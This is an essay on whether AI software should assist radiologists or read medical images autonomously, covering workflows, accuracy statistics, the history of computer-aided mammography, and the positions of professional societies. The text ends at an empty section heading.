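# AI as assistant or primary reader in diagnostic imaging: the case for specialist oversight in human and veterinary radiology

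## How an image is read and where AI can enter

Diagnostic imaging uses X-rays, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and similar techniques to look inside the body for disease or injury. Each examination, called a "study", needs a reader, who decides what the images show and reports it to the doctor or vet in charge of the patient. In human medicine the reader is usually a radiologist, a doctor who has specialised in this work. Veterinary medicine also has board-certified radiologists, but the general practitioner treating the animal usually reads the images. Machine-learning software can now do many parts of the reader's job, and some products write the whole report.

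The debate is over who should be the primary reader, the one whose interpretation the treating doctor or vet acts on. One side wants AI to sort studies, take measurements and point out findings while a specialist (a radiologist, or for animals a board-certified veterinary radiologist) reads every study. The other would let AI report some or all studies without a specialist. Two chest radiologists from the University of Pennsylvania, Warren Gefter and Saurabh Jha, argued these two sides at the Radiological Society of North America's meeting in December 2025. Carey reports in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that Gefter said current models are not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough to read chest X-rays alone. Jha replied that a chest X-ray is a data point, like a white blood cell count, which no pathologist re-verifies by hand. The question differs for animals because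 the alternative to the software is often a general practitioner, and no regulator vets the software before sale.

### From the request to the signed report

A family doctor requests a chest X-ray for a patient with a cough and a fever. *The diagnostic radiology life cycle* (2025), a guide from the Royal College of Radiologists, the UK's professional body for the field, divides the path of such a request into three stages: before, during and after imaging.

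The process begins when a doctor writes down the patient's history and what they want to know, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. The radiology department then checks that an X-ray is a sensible way to find out. Software can suggest a suitable test, but in the UK it cannot approve an X-ray, because the law requires a human to justify each use of radiation.

A radiographer then takes the image, checks that it is good enough to answer the question and sends it to the hospital's image archive. Without AI, the study goes straight onto the worklist, the queue from which radiologists take their next case. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a draft for consultation in 2026, describes a workflow in which the radiographer's "exam completed" entry starts the AI analysis, and the study joins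 the worklist only once the results are back. The worklist can then be sorted by those results as well as by the patient's location and the urgency the referrer gave, so a suspected collapsed lung can move ahead of routine films.

A radiologist first searches the image. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, tracked the eyes of six radiology residents and two medical students as they read bedside chest X-rays. When they wrote free-text reports, they took an average of 88 seconds and made about 205 rapid eye movements per image. The search has to go beyond the referrer's question, because the X-ray of a patient with pneumonia may also show a small tumour at the top of the other lung. Software can mark areas worth checking.

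The reader next compares the image with the patient's earlier studies. A shadow that has not changed in six years means something different from one that was absent last month. AI can fetch the old images and point out what has changed, and newer systems can describe the changes in writing. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) presents MAIRA-X, a model that drafts chest X-ray reports covering change over time and the position of catheters and tubes. But according to Carey, the mistakes Gefter listed in the 2025 debate included AI drafts that referred to earlier studies when the patient had none.

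Interpreting a finding means deciding what it represents. The same white patch at the base of a lung may be infection, fluid, collapsed lung tissue or a tumour, and fever, blood tests and the patient's history help to decide which. AI can contribute by grading how suspicious a finding looks. The radiologist then writes or dictates the report, or edits one that AI has drafted. Under the Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025), the conclusion should answer the clinical question, explain any uncertainty and give specific recommendations, and a named human author must review and approve everything AI contributed. AI may also check the radiologist's report. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, describes software that compares the radiologist's text with its own image findings and raises an alert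 only where the two disagree.

### The roles of AI, from least to most autonomous

Triage changes only the order in which humans read studies. Under a rule of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical software for sale, triage software notifies clinicians of an urgent study, does not point to any location in the image and "does not remove cases from a reading queue" (text reproduced by FindLaw). A human still looks at every study. But the word has a second, almost opposite use. The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) uses "computer-triage" for devices that can classify some patients as normal so that no clinician needs to look at their images. This is a far bigger step than reordering a queue, and a buyer who hears only the word "triage" could easily confuse the two.

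Measurement software calculates values such as the width of the heart relative to the chest or the diameter of a nodule. The FDA does not count measuring a tumour that has already been identified as detection. A human reads the study and decides whether the measurement matters.

Computer-aided detection (CADe) marks a region of the image that may be abnormal. A typical product draws a box around a possible lung nodule but does not assess how serious it might be. Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) adds that assessment, for instance as a probability that the nodule is cancer, or as a disease type or stage. With either tool, a human looks at the whole image. According to Vara, a Berlin company that makes breast-screening software, almost all breast AI in recent years has been CADx.

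The radiologist can see these marks from the start (concurrent reading) or only after forming an opinion (second reading). The order matters because people tend to accept a machine's answer even when their own would have been better (automation bias). For trainees, the Royal College of Radiologists favours marks that can be switched off for the first look, since readers can't "unsee" permanent ones. Much European breast screening relies on double reading, in which two people read each study independently. Software can replace one of them, in which case a human still reads every study.

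In report drafting, AI writes the text and a human is supposed to check it against the images, which shifts the human's work from writing to correcting. In a study by Khoobi and colleagues, readers needed 88 seconds per X-ray with free text, 37 with an empty structured template and 25 when AI had filled in the template, so most of the time saved came from the template. Agreement with a panel of six expert radiologists rose with the AI from 0.60 to 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. But the software alone scored 0.81, which means the readers' edits, on balance, moved the drafts further from the experts' answer. None of the readers was a fully qualified specialist, and the software was trained on images from the same hospital, so the gap may differ elsewhere.

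With normal-only autonomy, a human no longer looks at every image. The software reports the studies it classes as clearly normal by itself and passes the rest to a human. Oxipit (2025) sells a European-certified product that does this for chest X-rays, and Vara has the same kind of certification for screening mammograms.

In full autonomous reading, AI reports every study, normal or abnormal, without a person looking first. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical AI agents, found no current system that fully reaches its top level of autonomy. That level is demanding, though, as it covers work from checking image quality to scheduling follow-up. Even Gefter, in Carey's account, said that autonomous AI is already used for a single narrow question, tuberculosis screening, in places with many cases and few resources.

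Calling software "autonomous" does not establish whether anyone has looked at the image. *CPT Appendix S*, the American Medical Association's guide to describing AI in US billing codes, uses the term for software that generates an interpretation without a doctor's concurrent involvement. At the lowest of the three autonomous levels, a doctor must still accept or reject what the software recommends.

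### Sensitivity, specificity and the trouble with accuracy

Researchers test these tools by counting how often the software matches a reference standard, which is the answer treated as correct. That answer may come from surgery, a tissue sample, later follow-up or the agreement of several experts.

Suppose AI classifies 1,000 studies, of which 30 are abnormal. This is roughly the proportion in breast screening, where about 97% of studies are normal, according to Vara. The performance figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

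| | Really abnormal | Really normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output: abnormal | 27 | 97 | 124 |
| AI output: normal | 3 | 873 | 876 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal studies that the software labels abnormal, in this example 27 of 30, or 90%. Specificity is the share of normal studies that it labels normal, 873 of 970, or 90%. Negative predictive value is the share of studies labelled normal that are actually normal, 873 of 876, or 99.7%. Prevalence is the share of all studies that are abnormal, 30 of 1,000, or 3%.

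The software's accuracy, the share of all its answers that are right, is 90%. A program that marked every study "normal" would have an accuracy of 97% and a specificity of 100%, but it would find no disease. When nearly all studies are normal, a high accuracy figure mostly reflects how common normal studies are.

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and Teague, 2025) evaluates AI drafting in clinical use. Across 97,651 radiograph studies, the model flagged unexpected, clinically significant pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can collapse it) with a specificity of 99.9% and a sensitivity of 72.7%, so it missed more than one in four cases. Its overall accuracy would still exceed 99% if no more than 3% of studies contained such a pneumothorax.

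Negative predictive value can flatter in the same way, because it depends on prevalence *p*:

$$\text{NPV} = \frac{\text{specificity} \times (1-p)}{\text{specificity} \times (1-p) + (1-\text{sensitivity}) \times p}$$

If the software in the table were used on a hospital ward where 300 of 1,000 studies are abnormal, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed at 90%, it would label 660 studies normal and be wrong about 30 of them. Its negative predictive value would fall from 99.7% to 95.5%, meaning that disease would be present in one "normal" study in 22 rather than one in 292. In practice, sensitivity and specificity may also change, since sicker patients can have more obvious disease or more confusing images. A figure from a screening programme therefore cannot be assumed to hold in an emergency department.

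The consequences of a wrong "normal" depend on the software's role. If the software only does triage, the three missed studies in the table wait longer in the queue, but a radiologist still reads them. If it does CADe, they arrive without a mark, and the radiologist may still find the disease. Under normal-only autonomy, all three patients get a normal report. A developer can make this rarer by using a stricter threshold for "clearly normal", which increases sensitivity, but the software then clears fewer studies and leaves more for humans to read.

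### In the loop and on the loop

Nearly everyone in the debate wants some human oversight, but the term covers two different jobs. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, call a human "in the loop" when that person reviews the AI's output and decides what to do with it. A human "on the loop" reviews selected cases, or those the software has escalated, after the AI has acted. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make a similar distinction with an example from radiology. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient is doing real-time oversight, while someone who watches many cases for drift, a change in the tool's performance after deployment, is doing systemic oversight. The second person can notice that misses are rising and switch the system off, but that may be too late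 for a patient whose X-ray the software has already cleared.

Sources differ on what counts as "off the loop". *In the Loop, On the Loop, Off the Loop* (Hughes, 2026) applies the term to the autonomous clearing of normal chest X-rays with quality checks in the background, while Vara presents a comparable arrangement for mammograms as keeping a human on the loop.

Having a radiologist in the loop also doesn't prove that the radiologist has read the study. A radiologist can sign an AI draft after a glance, and the signature looks the same as one that follows a careful search. The Royal College of Radiologists warns against AI-generated formats that "imply a degree of scrutiny that has not taken place". Poursoltan and colleagues point out that a draft with few edits may have been accurate or may have been reviewed carelessly, which makes careless review hard to detect from the outside.

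Jha and Gefter are closer on this point than their opening positions suggest. Carey reports that Jha agrees radiologists need to be in the loop, just not for every X-ray, and that Gefter proposes letting AI read the findings it can report with high certainty and pass the uncertain ones to a radiologist. Both would keep radiologists in charge of the service, but they differ over how much of the reading AI can be trusted to do so far.

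## How human radiology settled on keeping the specialist as reader

When Gefter and Jha made their argument in 2025, their profession already had a policy that software may help but a radiologist reads the study. The formal policy dates only from 2020, but by then radiologists had already used an earlier generation of reading software for two decades, with poor results.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

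The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammograms in 1998. It had little in common with current AI and could not learn from the cancers it missed. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* that engineers had to define in advance the shape, size and texture of whatever the program should look for.

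Computer-aided detection (CAD) was attractive as a second reader because two readers find more small cancers than one, and most American clinics could not afford a second radiologist. In 2002 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying more for mammograms read with CAD. By 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of mammograms, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) put the cost of CAD at over $400 million a year and called the evidence that it improved accuracy sparse.

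In 2007, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published a large study of CAD in everyday practice. It covered 429,345 mammograms, taken from 222,135 women at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Within a year of screening, 2,351 of the women were diagnosed with breast cancer. Seven facilities began using CAD during the study, so the researchers could compare each one's readings before and after. Specificity at those seven fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, NEJM Clinician reports, which means that about 128 of every 1,000 women without cancer got an abnormal reading, up from 98. The share of abnormal readings that turned out to be cancer dropped from 4.1% to 3.2%. Biopsies rose by 19.7% while the cancer detection rate stayed the same, according to Contemporary OB/GYN. Sensitivity rose, but the increase was not statistically significant, according to Health Imaging's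 *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*.

In an editorial quoted in MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*, Ferris Hall called the results surprising and disappointing. They were not conclusive, since only seven sites had switched to CAD and their radiologists were new to it. Two studies published the following year were more favourable. One, led by Gromet, compared a single reader, a single reader with CAD, and two readers. CAD raised the single reader's sensitivity and only slightly increased the number of women called back, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a randomised trial of 31,057 women, tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers, and found that both arrangements detected nearly the same share of cancers. If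 two readers are better than one, CAD must have helped the single reader, at least under trial conditions.

In ordinary practice, however, a 2011 follow-up again found more women recalled and no gain in sensitivity. Lehman and colleagues then compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD against 129,807 read without it. The readers were 271 radiologists at 66 facilities, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015). Sensitivity, specificity and the detection rate for invasive cancer did not differ. Radiologists using CAD found more ductal carcinoma in situ, according to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography*. These abnormal cells are confined to a milk duct, and some would never have caused harm.

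A comparison like this can mislead if the best readers happen to work at places without the software, so the researchers also looked at radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without it. England and Jiang (2015) point out in *Computer-aided detection not associated with improved accuracy in digital screening mammography* that these radiologists were less sensitive when they used CAD. They may have searched less carefully where the program had left no mark, but these data can't confirm that.

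In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton urged Congress to end Medicare payments for CAD and to withhold broad investment in new technologies until large real-world tests had proved their worth. Pillar reports that Fenton acknowledged that better digital images might have erased a benefit CAD once had.

Much of the problem was the order of events. Approval came first, then payment, then near-universal use, and nobody published a test on this scale until nine years after approval. Radiologists who now ask for evidence before software reads images alone can point to that history. But CAD was only an assistant to specialists, who looked at every mammogram and did not reliably discard its false alarms. Its failure therefore counts at least as much against the specialist oversight that radiologists went on to defend as against autonomous reading. The software may well have been poor, and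 a better program may well help its reader more, but that claim about newer tools needs its own evidence.

### Hinton's forecast

In 2016, a year after Lehman's paper, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten, as quoted in The New Republic, but the five-year prediction is better remembered. He also compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote at the edge of the cliff, a line cited in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*. The doctor who wrote the New Republic essay was at college at the time and knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

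In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, the economist Joshua Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted that AI would do the diagnostic task without human help, which was within his expertise. Whether to stop training radiologists also depended on many things outside his expertise, such as how many scans doctors would order.

The advice now looks wrong. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has about 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, and the American College of Radiology (ACR), the specialty's main US professional body, expects the national supply to grow by 26% over 30 years. These figures come from Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that radiology jobs will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, against 3% for all occupations, according to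 CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Radiologists' average pay in 2025 was $571,000 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Ageing populations and growing demand for scans explain much of this. AI may have added to it. José Luis del Cura, a former president of the Spanish radiology society, told Xataka that AI tools have often, paradoxically, increased demand for reports. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that 56% of British radiology departments say AI has made no difference to their workload, and 37% say it has increased it.

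In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects AI and radiologists to do most image interpretation together.

Some radiologists, including Ángel Morales, who coordinates the Spanish society's AI commission, argue that clinical judgement cannot be automated. Morales told Xataka that radiologists were never replaced because they weigh context, decide under uncertainty and take responsibility. He may be right, but the job figures show only that hospitals wanted more radiologists. Hospitals could have wanted more even if software had matched radiologists at reading chest X-rays, as long as the number of scans kept rising and a doctor's signature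 was still required. Hinton's missed deadline is a good reason to distrust such deadlines, but it is much weaker evidence about how well a machine can read scans.

### The 2020 letter to the FDA

At a public FDA workshop on AI in radiological imaging on 25 and 26 February 2020, several researchers and developers suggested how the agency might authorise software that works without a radiologist. The ACR and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected in a joint letter dated 30 June and signed by their chairs, Howard Fleishon and Bruce Haffty (ACR and RSNA, 2020). According to Ridley, in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, they had in mind programs that identify normal examinations or rule out critical diseases. Their objection therefore covered software that works alone only on normal examinations, as well as software that reads everything.

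They asked the FDA not to create a route to market for autonomous software until the AI it had already cleared was in wider use and had a documented record of safety and effectiveness under supervision. RAPS (2020) also quotes their view that the FDA was unlikely to be able to vouch for autonomous AI without more rigorous testing and surveillance throughout a product's life.

Their reasons were mostly practical. Hospitals use different scanners with different settings, and researchers had often found that algorithms performed poorly across mixed groups of patients. There were no research-based criteria for judging whether a program would work well at a new site, and no clear way to make sure it kept working over the years. Fleishon and Haffty also argued that software meant to work without a physician had to be as safe and effective as one, which included using whatever context was available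 and noticing things the referring doctor had not asked about.

Better software and better monitoring could remove all of these obstacles, and Fleishon and Haffty's wording allows for that. They wrote that autonomous algorithms "should not be implemented at this time", that the necessary safety was "a long way off", and that the value of human interpretation "cannot currently be replaced", but they did not argue that a machine must never read an image alone.

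They even named a kind of autonomous software they would welcome. A CT scan taken after a car crash may also show emphysema, a fatty liver or thin bones. Radiologists often notice these conditions, but the findings get buried in the report and never reach the patient's list of medical problems. An algorithm could measure them and send the results straight to the patient's care team, without taking any studies off a radiologist's worklist.

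The societies also defended the rules for assistive software. In March 2021 the ACR, the RSNA and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine opposed a proposal by the outgoing US health secretary to exempt several device types, including AI for triage, detection and diagnosis, from premarket notification. At that step, a maker shows the FDA that a new device is equivalent to one already on sale. ACR's *Radiology Societies Urge HHS to Reject Proposed Deregulation of Specific AI Software* (2021) calls it a "midnight" proposal. In February 2026, ACR (2026) and RSNA (2026) filed comments on a petition that revived the idea.

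### Conditions for letting software read alone

The American position became international in January 2024, when Brady and colleagues published a statement on behalf of five societies: the ACR, the RSNA, and the radiology societies of Canada, Europe, and Australia and New Zealand. They asked regulators to distinguish clearly between advisory, semi-automated and automated systems, and to demand more evidence and a longer track record as autonomy increases. They wrote that even a report that a patient is normal or stable can dramatically change that patient's care, and they suspected that such decisions would need human co-supervision "for some time".

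Unlike the 2020 letter, the statement lists requirements for autonomous use. The software should meet stringent performance standards and be tested continuously, because accuracy figures from a vendor or a regulatory file may not hold in a different hospital. Staff should know how it tends to fail and have a simple way to switch it off. Its actions should be easy to identify afterwards, and the hospital needs a procedure for fixing failures so that they don't recur.

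Monitoring is the hardest of these conditions to meet. Performance can shift unintentionally. Brady and colleagues mention a breast-screening product whose recall rate changed substantially after a software update, and users had to reset the threshold. With an assistive tool, the radiologist usually catches a wrong output before the report goes out, and the department can track the tool's accuracy by comparing its output with the radiologists' reports. Neither safeguard is available if no radiologist reads the studies. Brady and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as checking random samples of cases, testing whether an image resembles the training images, and running a second model alongside the first. They concede that comprehensive monitoring methods "are not yet mature", and that a system that detects errors after the fact will let some through until enough data have built up.

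They were less sure about places with few radiologists, where autonomous AI might offer a diagnosis when no skilled reader is available, though perhaps without the nuance of human judgement. They called this a complex ethical question and did not answer it.

The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists (RANZCR) has taken a firmer line. *The College Unveils Standards of Practice for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) presented its AI standards as the first from any such professional body in the world. RANZCR's *Autonomous AI Position Paper*, published in August 2024, recommends keeping a human in the loop. A summary published the next month (RANZCR, 2024) sets no time limit: "No matter how advanced the AI, human professionals must remain involved". Read literally, that rules out autonomous reading permanently, which neither the 2020 letter nor the 2024 statement does. John Slavotinek,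 the college's president at the time, gave a reason in a release carried by Oncology News Australia (*RANZCR*): people and machines process information in quite separate ways. That is a reason to expect them to make different mistakes, and so to check one against the other, but it does not establish that the human must always do the checking.

Slavotinek, who also co-wrote the 2024 statement, later sounded less absolute. In his farewell message as president in December 2025 (RANZCR, 2025), he wrote that radiologists understand the clinical context better than AI does and will need to supervise it and sometimes overrule it, but he also called accurate autonomous interpretation of imaging studies "a real possibility".

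Britain's Royal College of Radiologists has moved in a similar direction. In January 2026 it described autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced", but said that it could, in time, play a greater part in diagnosis and noted that several large UK trials are exploring such uses. On 5 February the College put its position more bluntly in a joint statement with medical physicists and radiographers, announced in the Society of Radiographers' *The AI healthcare 'revolution' must be led by expert clinicians* (2026). According to the version in the College's *Expert clinicians must be at the forefront of AI healthcare revolution*, AI "must enhance, not replace, clinical expertise".

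The European Society of Radiology (ESR) has concentrated on the EU's AI Act, and *Guiding AI in radiology* (Kotter, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2025) sets out the society's recommendations for implementing it. The society also asked officials, in *ESR answers to the consultation on AI Act prohibitions*, to explain the phrase "varying levels of autonomy", since the same definition would cover a simple fracture detector and a far more independent system. Morales told Xataka that the Act already forbids AI to replace the radiologist, because diagnostic AI counts as high-risk and needs effective supervision. In practice the boundary looks less firm, since Oxipit and Vara both hold European certification for software that clears normal studies on its own.

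### Caution or self-interest

Five societies on three continents agree that a radiologist should remain the reader, and all five represent radiologists. They may have taken this position because the evidence called for caution, or because the profession was protecting its work, with help from the rules on payment and liability.

The case for caution starts with CAD, software that radiologists had watched pass regulatory review and spread almost everywhere with little or no benefit. Some critics had no apparent stake in the outcome, including Fenton, who worked in a department of family and community medicine and reported no relevant financial interests. The societies later fought to keep premarket checks on assistive software, which leaves the radiologist in place, so fear for their jobs can hardly have been the main motive. Radiologists are not avoiding AI, either. According to the Royal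 College of Radiologists, 69% of UK radiology departments use it, and 78% of members who answered a recent survey support its use in their specialty.

There is also good evidence for the view that radiologists acted out of self-interest. *Summary of the proceedings of the International Forum 2021* records that the European society titled the forum "A more visible radiologist can never be replaced by AI". In a passage on ethics, Brady and colleagues advise radiologists to "stay relevant" by using their skills to promote safe AI. In 2020, the ACR and RSNA welcomed only one kind of autonomous software, and it would not have taken any work away from radiologists.

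Payment also gave hospitals a reason to keep the radiologist as reader. CAD spread quickly once Medicare paid extra for a human reading that included it. Insurers rarely pay for AI today, so hospitals have to find the money elsewhere. According to Brady and colleagues, a fee-for-service hospital can recover the cost through shorter stays, faster emergency departments, quicker scans, and more findings that need follow-up. It can achieve all of these with the radiologist still in place, and the extra follow-up brings in more work.

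Liability may matter even more. In its draft guidance on AI in reporting workflows, the Royal College of Radiologists expects radiologists to hold medicolegal responsibility for interpretation whether or not they have used AI. A hospital that removed the radiologist would then also remove the person who answers for mistakes, and nobody has settled who would take on that responsibility. The college mentions several proposals, including one that would make the manufacturer solely liable when its software works autonomously. It also wants a national debate to cover cases in which failing to use AI might count as malpractice.

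Some hospital managers say openly that regulation is holding them back from replacing radiologists with AI. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the chief executive of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the US, told a conference that it could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if regulation allowed, and save a lot of money. He also said that AI is now better than people at spotting breast cancers. Managers also have a financial interest in the question, because replacing radiologists would cut their payroll.

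An argument can be sound whatever the motives of the people making it. The strongest evidence for the self-interest explanation is how differently radiologists treated the two kinds of software. They adopted CAD on thin evidence when it brought extra payment and kept them as readers, then asked for far more proof before accepting software that would work without them. Part of that difference is reasonable, because nobody checks an autonomous program's mistakes before they reach the patient, and radiologists had by then learned something from CAD. But I would not attribute all of it to caution. Nobody has attached numbers to the conditions for accepting autonomous software. Brady and colleagues call for "stringent performance standards" without giving a sensitivity, a trial size or an acceptable rate of missed disease, so a professional society could keep finding the evidence insufficient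 if it wished to.

### The position at the end of 2026

Professional policy keeps the specialist as reader for now. No major radiology society has endorsed general autonomous reading, and the ACR added a practice parameter on imaging AI in 2026. Whether specialists will keep that role is much less settled. The RSNA let Jha argue the opposing case at its 2025 meeting, and both Slavotinek and the Royal College of Radiologists now treat accurate autonomous reading as a future possibility.

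In 2020, the ACR and RSNA wanted cleared AI to be in wider use first, and that has largely happened. The RSNA counts more than 1,000 algorithms with FDA clearance, over three quarters of them for radiology. The two organizations also wanted documented safety and effectiveness under supervision. Radiologists are among the people best placed to collect this evidence, but there is less of it so far. In a European survey that Brady and colleagues cite, a large majority of respondents did not regularly check the accuracy of the AI they used.

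The argument inside the profession has shifted. In 2020 Fleishon and Haffty mainly doubted that software could read well enough. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, published in September in a newsletter of the RSNA's journals, Wu (2026) accepts that AI can begin to interpret images and sees little reason for radiologists to keep repetitive tasks that it does reliably. But she argues that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to notice when the AI is wrong.

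## The case for using AI only as an assistant

The case for keeping a specialist on every study does not depend on radiologists being better readers than software. Its supporters can accept that a program beats the average radiologist and still want the radiologist to look. As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. Every reader makes mistakes, and a mistake does most of its harm when nobody corrects it before the patient's doctor acts on it.
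2. When software assists, a specialist still reads the study and can correct the software. When software reads alone, nobody is due to look again.
3. A specialist adds something that the software lacks, by searching for anything that might be wrong, using the patient's history and making different mistakes.
4. Taking specialists off some studies has costs beyond those studies. One fault recurs wherever hospitals use the same program, and radiologists get less practice at recognising normal images.
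5. So a specialist should read every study, with software assisting, until someone shows that a service without that reading is at least as safe.

### One missed nodule in four roles

The harm an error does depends on more than how often it happens. Brady and colleagues advise buyers of AI to consider four things about each likely error: its frequency (*f*), the chance that someone notices it (*d*), the chance that a noticed error gets corrected (*c*), and the effect on the patient if it stands (*h*). They give no formula, but the simplest way to combine the four is:

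$$\text{expected harm} = f \times (1 - d \times c) \times h$$

As an invented example, suppose a program misses a lung nodule in 2 of every 1,000 X-rays, and a radiologist corrects three in four of those misses (*d* = 0.75). One nodule per 2,000 X-rays then goes unreported. A program working alone (*d* = 0) would have to miss only a quarter as many nodules as this one to do equally well. If the radiologist signs reports without looking at the X-rays, *d* falls close to zero.

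Now take a single patient, a woman of 60 with a cough, whose chest X-ray shows a 12-millimetre nodule partly hidden behind the collarbone.

If triage software misses a nodule, the X-ray keeps its ordinary place in the queue and a radiologist reads it later. Some products would miss it even when working perfectly, because they don't look for nodules. Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage looks only for pneumothorax and fluid around the lung, according to the FDA record republished by Innolitics, a consultancy. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) lists delay as a risk of such software, and adds that a flag on one patient's study can push other patients back. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 330,000 X-rays in the UK waiting over 30 days for a report.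 The FDA also warns that staff may use the triage result as a diagnosis. A doctor who treats an unflagged X-ray as normal is using the software as an autonomous reader, which it was not tested for.

A program that only measures nodules could make a similar mistake by leaving out the part of this one behind the collarbone and reporting a diameter of 7 millimetres. The radiologist can compare the number with the image and measure again. If nobody does, the patient may get her follow-up scan too late. Some outputs are harder to check than a diameter. Brady and colleagues note that people can't easily reproduce certain quantitative results at scale, and that only long follow-up can show whether a risk score was right.

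Detection software might miss a nodule behind the collarbone and draw a box around a harmless shadow in the other lung. The radiologist still has the whole image and may find the nodule anyway. But a wrong prompt can also be worse than none. A radiologist who would have searched behind the collarbone may stop at the box, or feel reassured because the software marked nothing there.

If the program reports alone, the family doctor receives a normal report and tells the patient that her X-ray was clear. Nash and colleagues propose two safeguards that could still catch the missed nodule. The doctor could ask a radiologist to review the X-ray, and radiologists would re-read a random selection of the studies the software has cleared. But a normal report removes much of the doctor's reason to ask, and a sample of one study in twenty would have a 95% chance of leaving hers out. The nodule may not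 be found until her symptoms get worse.

This ranking fits the five societies' call for more evidence as AI autonomy increases. The Royal College of Radiologists also wants regulators to require more evidence when an output could have a greater effect on the patient.

### Arguments that better software could answer

A chest X-ray taken to look for pneumonia also shows the ribs, spine, shoulders and top of the abdomen, and a radiologist may report a broken rib or a misplaced tube that nobody asked about. Many AI tools detect far fewer kinds of problem. The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) covers software that marks specific targets, such as lung nodules on X-rays. Samsung's Auto Lung Nodule Detection marks only suspected nodules between 10 and 30 millimetres across, according to Innolitics, and the maker excludes patients who have other kinds of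 lung lesion.

A hospital that bought ten AI tools, each built to detect one condition, would still leave other conditions unchecked. These gaps matter most when AI is allowed to clear normal X-rays without a radiologist, because calling an X-ray normal means ruling out every finding that matters, and the tools can report only that they found none of their ten conditions.

Developers can instead train a program to separate normal from abnormal X-rays without a list, but somebody must then decide what "normal" means. Nash and colleagues, who favour careful adoption of such software, write that no agreed definition exists. One study they cite reserves "normal" for X-rays with no chronic changes or anatomical variants, and calls those with minor findings "unremarkable". Lungs that look normal for an elderly patient with chronic disease would be worrying in a healthy 20-year-old. Nash and colleagues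 want professional bodies or regulators to agree on a definition before hospitals use the software, and manufacturers to disclose the definition they used.

The argument from open-ended reading fails when an image is read to answer one specific question. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* mentions that a few programs, such as IDx-DR, are cleared to work without a physician reading the image. IDx-DR only has to check photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. For general X-rays, the argument would fail if a program could reliably report everything radiologists do, including rare findings. Models such as MAIRA-X already draft whole reports and aren't limited to a short list of findings, so progress in AI could undermine this argument more directly than any of the others.

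Even a perfect reading of the image may not make a good report. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss whose chest X-ray is normal but who may still need a CT scan. A program that writes "normal" has classified the image correctly but left out the most important advice. According to Nash and colleagues, British radiation rules define reporting as a clinical evaluation that includes the implications of the result, so this report would be incomplete.

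In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in an experiment that giving professional radiologists contextual information improved their performance, while giving them AI predictions did not, on average. The first result supports keeping a reader who knows the patient's history, but the second complicates the case for giving that reader an AI assistant.

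The argument from context fails if software receives the same information as a radiologist and uses it equally well. Even an accurate image classifier can't take the patient's smoking into account unless someone connects the software to the request or the medical record. Radiologists have the same problem when the request lists only "cough". The argument also fails if the referring doctor supplies the context. A family doctor who knows about the smoking and the weight loss can order the CT scan whatever the report recommends, which fits Jha's comparison of a chest X-ray with a blood count.

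### Arguments that would remain

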